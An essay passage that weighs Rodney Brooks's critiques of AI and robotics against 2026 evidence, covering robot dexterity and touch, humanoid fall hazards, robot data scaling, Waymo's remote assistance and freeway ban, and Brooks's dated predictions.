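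The distinction still helps to explain why test scores overstate what models can do at work, but it explains less than it did in 2018. The models of 2026 have thousands of abilities, compared with one for Slagle's program, and the share of freelance projects they can finish has risen about sixteenfold in a year. Defenders of the distinction would have to say in advance what result would change their minds before it could be tested.

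An employer could look for one such result by giving a standard test to a model and a large group of job applicants. The model and the applicants who scored about as well as it did would then do a varied set of new tasks from the job. If the model did as well as those applicants on nearly all the tasks, including ones unlike anything on the test, its score would be as good a guide to its abilities as theirs were to their own, and Brooks's distinction would be wrong for that kind of work. If the model did much worse on many tasks, even with the same information and the same chance to revise, Brooks would still be right.

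A smaller experiment of this kind gave a mixed result. Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game that is nearly ten years old, and then on its 2026 sequel, about which the models had much less information. GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of games at the original's basic difficulty and 17 percent at its hardest. It won 35 percent at the sequel's hardest setting, which is somewhat easier than the original's. This suggests that it had not simply memorized advice about the old game. The best human players win an estimated 85 percent of games at the original's hardest setting and about 95 percent at the sequel's.

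## Robots and driverless cars in the physical world

AI has moved much further into office work than physical work. Four of the seven abilities that Brooks found missing in 2018 matter mostly to machines that move among people: perception, manipulation, diagnosis and repair, and relating behavior to maps. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks compared machines with children. A four-year-old, he wrote, can walk into an unfamiliar house, open doors with handles they have never seen, climb the stairs and find their way around. A nine-year-old can do nearly everything a delivery driver does, as long as the packages are light.

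### Four abilities in 2026

Machines have improved most at perception. Many robots now start from models trained on huge collections of pictures and text, so they can recognize things they have never handled. In 2023 a Google robot could move a soda can to a photograph of Taylor Swift on request, although she had not appeared in its robot training. Recognizing objects is easier than understanding a situation. In November 2025 an empty car from Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, came down the steep street where Brooks lives and met a parked delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out. A human driver would have turned around, but the car tried three times to squeeze past. Each time, Brooks walked toward it to protect the truck's driver, whom he thinks it had not detected.

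People can pull their keys from a pocket without looking, and delivery workers steady a stack of packages with their elbows and hips. Most robots at work still use two parallel fingers or suction cups. Suction has improved a lot, partly because companies switched to plastic bags that the cups can lift without tearing. In 2018 Brooks considered picking goods from warehouse shelves an unsolved problem, but it is now partly solved. Vulcan, a robot with force sensors that Amazon introduced in 2025, can handle about three quarters of the kinds of items in the company's warehouses, and people handle the rest.

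For AI, recognizing a physical problem has become much easier than fixing it. An LLM with a camera could probably report that the roof had blown off a house, which no robot Brooks knew of in 2018 would have noticed. But when a passenger leaves a Waymo's door open, the company pays a gig worker around $20 to shut it. Brooks also imagined a robot receiving flat-pack furniture in a house it had never seen, and listed nine tasks, from noticing the delivery to joining the parts. An LLM can now understand the instructions, but carrying the boxes up the steps, opening them without damage and holding two or three pieces together remain hard.

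Brooks had expected machines to master maps first. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. The best home robots now find their way around a floor very well, but they can't handle a single step. Four-legged robots climb stairs better than humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape), but they often slip and can't open an unfamiliar door. Videos of humanoids dancing and doing somersaults show moves practiced for one specific hard floor. In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps in it.

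### Brooks's case against learning dexterity from video

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Brooks argued that the companies building humanoids were training them the wrong way. Figure and Tesla had both said they would rely on video of people working. Tesla's employees wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing tasks such as folding shirts. The companies reasoned that learning from huge amounts of data had worked for speech, pictures and text, so it should also work for hands.

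Brooks replied that engineers had first put the speech, images and text into a suitable form. Speech systems cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands, using methods that go back to the telephone industry. Image networks keep neighboring points of a picture together. GPT-3 turns each token of text into 12,288 numbers. Much of this builds on technology people had developed to let someone far away hear, see or read the original later. Nobody has developed comparable technology for touch, and there is no standard way to record, store or replay it.

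He then argued that hands depend on touch. At Umeå University in Sweden, Roland Johansson filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see her hand and feel her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so the person can tighten their grip before it falls.

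Video therefore shows where people's fingers go but not how hard they press, which is information people use. Recording people who operate a robot by remote control is only a little better. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, pointed out that operators usually feel no force at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and can place things only to within one to three centimeters. That is good enough for folding towels, which may be why so many demonstrations involve laundry. Brooks preferred an experiment from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about ten centimeters away. The robot hand copies the person's movements, and its sensors record what it touches.

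Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most projects train a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings into the next movement. People seem to follow a plan made of subtasks, such as finding the match, gripping it and turning it around, and use touch to adjust each one. A robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. In January 2026 Brooks was still confident that the training data and goal were wrong, but he allowed that he might be mistaken to doubt that learning was the right approach at all.

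A reader raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and holds a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Another reader pointed out that skeptics had once made the same argument about language, that no machine could master it from text alone without seeing or feeling what the words refer to. This objection is harder to answer, because Brooks himself wrote that nobody had expected LLMs to do so well without such experience.

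His own 2018 essay contains evidence against giving touch so much weight. He wrote that anyone using a cheap plastic reach grabber, with two fingers and no feeling at the tips, is more dexterous than any robot hand in history. The user does feel some force through the handle, but the example still suggests that much of human dexterity comes from control of the hand rather than from its sensors.

### Why bigger robots are more dangerous

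Humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to correct every wobble. If the correction fails, the legs are already moving fast, and they can hit whoever is nearby. People feel safe around half-size humanoids, but the danger grows steeply with size. If every length in a robot increases by a factor s, its volume and mass increase by s³, so a robot twice as tall weighs eight times as much. Brooks concluded that it would need eight times the energy. That is probably too low for a fall, because the energy released is mass × gravity × height, and the height doubles as well, which makes it 16 times. (In January he wrote that the danger grows with the cube of the weight, but the cube applies to the height.)

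Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot. Standard safety rules increase the danger of a fall, because industrial robots must have a button that cuts the power, and a balancing robot falls over without power. Some companies now build lighter humanoids, but a light robot can't support an old person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs people want humanoids for. A reader who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories can keep robots in areas separate from people for now. He called 24 months a conservative estimate of the time until a robot could safely leave those areas.

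### Situated and embodied machines

Brooks traces these problems to a distinction he has made since 1991. A machine is situated if it responds directly to what is happening around it, rather than to a description of the world. It is embodied if it has a body whose actions affect the world and immediately change what it senses. He gave an example of each combination:

| Machine | Situated | Embodied |
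|---|---|---|
| A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | No | No |
| A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning, until a net catches it | No | Yes |
| A robot face that holds a conversation with suitable expressions and tone of voice | Yes | Only in its presence |
| A warehouse cart that avoids people and moves easily when someone pushes it, however heavy its load | Yes | Yes |

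A robot that cares for someone at home must notice when the person reaches out for support, and it must control its own weight and the force it applies as they lean on it. Brooks thinks current training ignores forces and inertia, and so produces "just apps with legs and arms." He makes an exception for suction cups. They bend to fit whatever they touch, so once a program has chosen where to place one, it hardly needs to control the force, and visual data may be enough to train it. How much a task depends on controlling force helps predict how soon robots will learn it. But even robots that must control force may not need explicit data about it, since software might learn to infer some of it from how objects move and bend.

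Robust.AI, a company Brooks founded, makes the warehouse cart in the table. Investors have asked him why he builds robots on wheels when humanoids will soon take over, so he has a financial interest in the answer. He also has unusual experience, because an earlier company of his sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories and laboratories.

### The case for training on more data

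Several companies are betting that robots can improve the way LLMs did. They take a model trained on pictures and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it produces movements as well as words. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, built one called π0.5 in April 2025. Its training included about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in roughly 100 homes. Nearly 98 percent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other robots and the web. A robot using π0.5 could put dishes in the sink or tidy a bedroom in homes it had never been in. In tests in unfamiliar rooms, the model did about as well as a version that had also trained in those rooms. The robot still made many mistakes and worked on only one floor.

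Holson had proposed fifteen tasks for a humanoid "Olympics," all things an eight-year-old can do, and Brooks used them to show how far robots had to go. Physical Intelligence soon took up the challenge. In December 2025 it reported that its robot, which had two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch, had done the hardest task in three of the five events, including using a key and washing a greasy frying pan. The robot succeeded in about half of its attempts, after several hours of demonstrations for each task. It could not hang up a dress shirt with an inside-out sleeve, one of the examples Brooks had chosen, because its gripper was too wide to fit in the sleeve.

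Practice also helps. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to more than double the speed at which a later model completed its hardest tasks. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. At Google DeepMind, versions of the Gemini Robotics model trained for particular long tasks succeeded 79 percent of the time on average, and every time at packing a lunch box.

Generalist, another robotics company, has published the closest thing to a scaling law for robots. In November 2025 it had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects, and it was adding 10,000 hours a week. It found that a model's error in predicting the next movement followed

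error = (c/D)^α,

where D is the amount of data and c and α are constants for each task. If α were 0.2, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by 37 percent. A smaller error doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes the task, but in April 2026 Generalist also reported success rates of 99 percent on a set of repetitive jobs such as folding boxes, up from 64 percent for earlier models. Each job took about an hour of robot data to learn.

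Researchers at Tsinghua University found a similar pattern in 2024 when they measured success instead of prediction error. Their robot did steadily better in new places as its training covered more places and objects, but extra demonstrations with the same objects soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for the robot to succeed about 90 percent of the time at two simple tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

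These results weaken Brooks's objection to video as well. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence tested whether video of people could teach its robots about situations that their own training had not covered. Models that had trained on many robots and tasks did about twice as well with the video as without it, while models with little robot training gained almost nothing. If that holds more widely, video may become useful once a robot has enough experience of its own to connect what it sees people do with its own movements.

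Companies choose which results to publish, and outside tests have been less impressive. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an early Physical Intelligence model in 2025, it completed about 42 percent of the average task over more than 300 trials. The Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison that year, in which the people running the robots did not know which model they were using. Training on about 1,700 hours of varied robot data cut the demonstrations needed for a new task by a factor of three to five, but the robots still had to learn each difficult task separately.

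Even a 99 percent success rate is low for a household robot. A robot that did 50 small jobs a day at that rate would fail about once every two days, and some of those failures would happen while it was handling a hot pan or working near a child.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that goes into a large LLM. At 240 words a minute, day and night, reading 13 trillion words would take about 103,000 years. Robots have far less recorded experience, and Goldberg called this difference the data gap.

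Generalist's 270,000 hours equal about 31 years of data, roughly 1/3,000 of Goldberg's figure. Adding 10,000 hours a week produces about 59 more years of data each year. At that pace, closing the gap would take about 1,700 years, or about eleven if the pace doubled every year. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock could close it in one year, but there would first have to be enough customer demand for a fleet that size.

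Goldberg doubts that the usual shortcuts for getting training data will be enough. Simulation works well for walking and flying but poorly for handling soft or slippery things, and exact three-dimensional movements are hard to recover from ordinary video. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell for a narrow job, then collecting data as they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which does this with package-sorting robots.

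People who expect faster progress reasonably reply that hours of reading and hours of robot work are not comparable. A robot doesn't have to learn what a frying pan is from robot data, because the model it starts from already learned that from pictures and text. Without this head start, the 400 hours behind π0.5 would not have been enough. The web helps much less with a skill like lifting a person, and nobody knows how large the remaining gap is for such skills. Goldberg's number is better read as a measure of how little robot data there is than as a forecast.

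### From a demonstration to a taxi service

Driverless cars show how long it can take to turn a convincing demonstration into a service. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2 percent of 2,849 miles, while they worked the pedals. Waymo opened its first driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. Developers spent most of the 25 years in between on the remaining situations, such as roadworks, pedestrians, and police officers directing traffic.

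Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). With nobody in the driver's seat, the car steers, brakes and plans the route. It still chooses where to pick people up, and Brooks complains that it rarely drops him right at his house.

Waymo's driverless cars get help from people working remotely. The company's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of the agents work in the Philippines. They answer questions from the car and suggest what it should do, but they don't drive it. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* adds that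 the car can reject a suggestion. Some American staff could make a stopped car move forward at two miles an hour, but Waymo said they had done so only in training.

Brooks wrote in January that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles. Newer data from California suggest that they do so much less often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 stops for remote help from July to September, or one every 204 miles and about four for every hundred rides. The count may leave out questions that staff answered while the car was moving. At one stop every 204 miles, the four million miles a week that Waymo's cars drove in February would produce fewer than two stops an hour for each agent on duty. One agent can therefore do a small part of the work of dozens of drivers, as long as the cars don't all need help at once.

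On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo told the state's regulator that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the staff could not keep up. Waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo acknowledged that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances," according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It then changed the software to give cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations.

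Human drivers also make mistakes in a power cut, but each can work out what to do without calling anyone. Cars that run the same software and depend on the same staff can all get stuck for the same reason. Brooks asked what would happen in a big earthquake, when the phone network might fail and the gig workers would have their own families to look after.

Waymo's cars have a much better record on safety than on handling unusual events. The company reported that over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so old miles may not reflect how the current cars drive. The sample is also still small for comparing deaths. American driving causes about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so average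 drivers would have caused only three or four over the distance Waymo's cars covered. The difference in injury crashes, though, is far too large to be due to chance.

In November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 on November 5, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and made changes before resuming in July, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo has stopped freeway rides throughout the country, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

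### Brooks's dates for cars and robots

In 2018 Brooks was reacting to much bolder promises. He still keeps a list of twenty predictions about driverless cars that industry executives made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his reading none had come true. His own predictions have been more accurate, though most are safe "no earlier than" dates.

| Prediction | Brooks's date in 2018 | Status in 2026, by his account |
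|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Will not happen in 2027 |
| A major city closes a sizable area to human drivers | Between 2027 and 2031 | No city is planning it, so the later date is in danger |
| A robot that carries a package from a van into a house | Demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
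| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration not before 2026, affordable product not before 2035 | No demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Very slow progress |

Waymo is expanding faster than the list might suggest. It served five cities at the end of 2025. By November 2026 it served 15, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), or 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Brooks had expected it to reach ten. Reaching 50 by the end of 2027 would still require more than tripling the number of cities in about a year.

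His newest predictions cover the decade to 2036. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands," and walking humanoids to remain unsafe near people unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism. Scientific American contrasts his view with that of Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that robot companies use for training. Huang said in March 2025 that the robotics problem would be solved in a few years, rather than five.

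Brooks also wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. This is the prediction most likely to fail early. By November 2025, a Figure humanoid had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, and Agility's Digit had moved over 100,000 containers in a Georgia warehouse. Each robot did one repetitive job, and neither company has shown that the work was profitable. Housework is much harder for robots than these jobs. When 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have staff guide the robot remotely through chores it could not do by itself.

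### Data, hardware or ideas

If a person can make a robot do a task by remote control, using only the robot's cameras and sensors, then the hardware is good enough and any failure to do the task alone is due to the software. In 2008, researchers at Stanford remotely controlled a robot called PR1 to tidy a living room and unload a dishwasher. Robots have therefore had good enough bodies for much ordinary housework for at least 18 years, as long as speed doesn't matter. Their bodies still aren't good enough to support a frail person or to fall safely next to a child, and more training data won't fix a gripper that is too wide for a sleeve. Brooks is right that somebody has to design new machines for those jobs.

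A lack of data explains much of the difficulty robots have with tasks that people can already do by operating them remotely. Robots have improved as companies collected more varied recordings, and that improvement began without a new theory of dexterity. Moravec's account of evolution also predicts that manual skill is harder for machines than mathematics, but it can't explain why the same simple grippers have become so much more capable in about three years.

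Driving is the best place to look for an idea that AI research is missing, because Waymo has plenty of data and sensors. Its cars have driven more than 400 times as far as someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years. They still drove into closed construction zones after engineers had spent months trying to prevent it. People sometimes do this too, and nobody has published rates that would allow a fair comparison. But a new driver needs to hear about such a mistake only once. Sutskever's complaint that models generalize much worse than people seems to apply to driverless cars as well.

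Waymo has built a large and unusually safe service despite this weakness by restricting where its cars go and having people help in unusual situations. Home robots could spread the same way, with remote staff taking over whenever one gets stuck. The rate of remote help would be a good measure of what is still missing. If it keeps falling as the machines gain experience, then they mainly lacked data. In California the rate was 4.9 stops per thousand miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, but six months is too short to tell whether it has leveled off.
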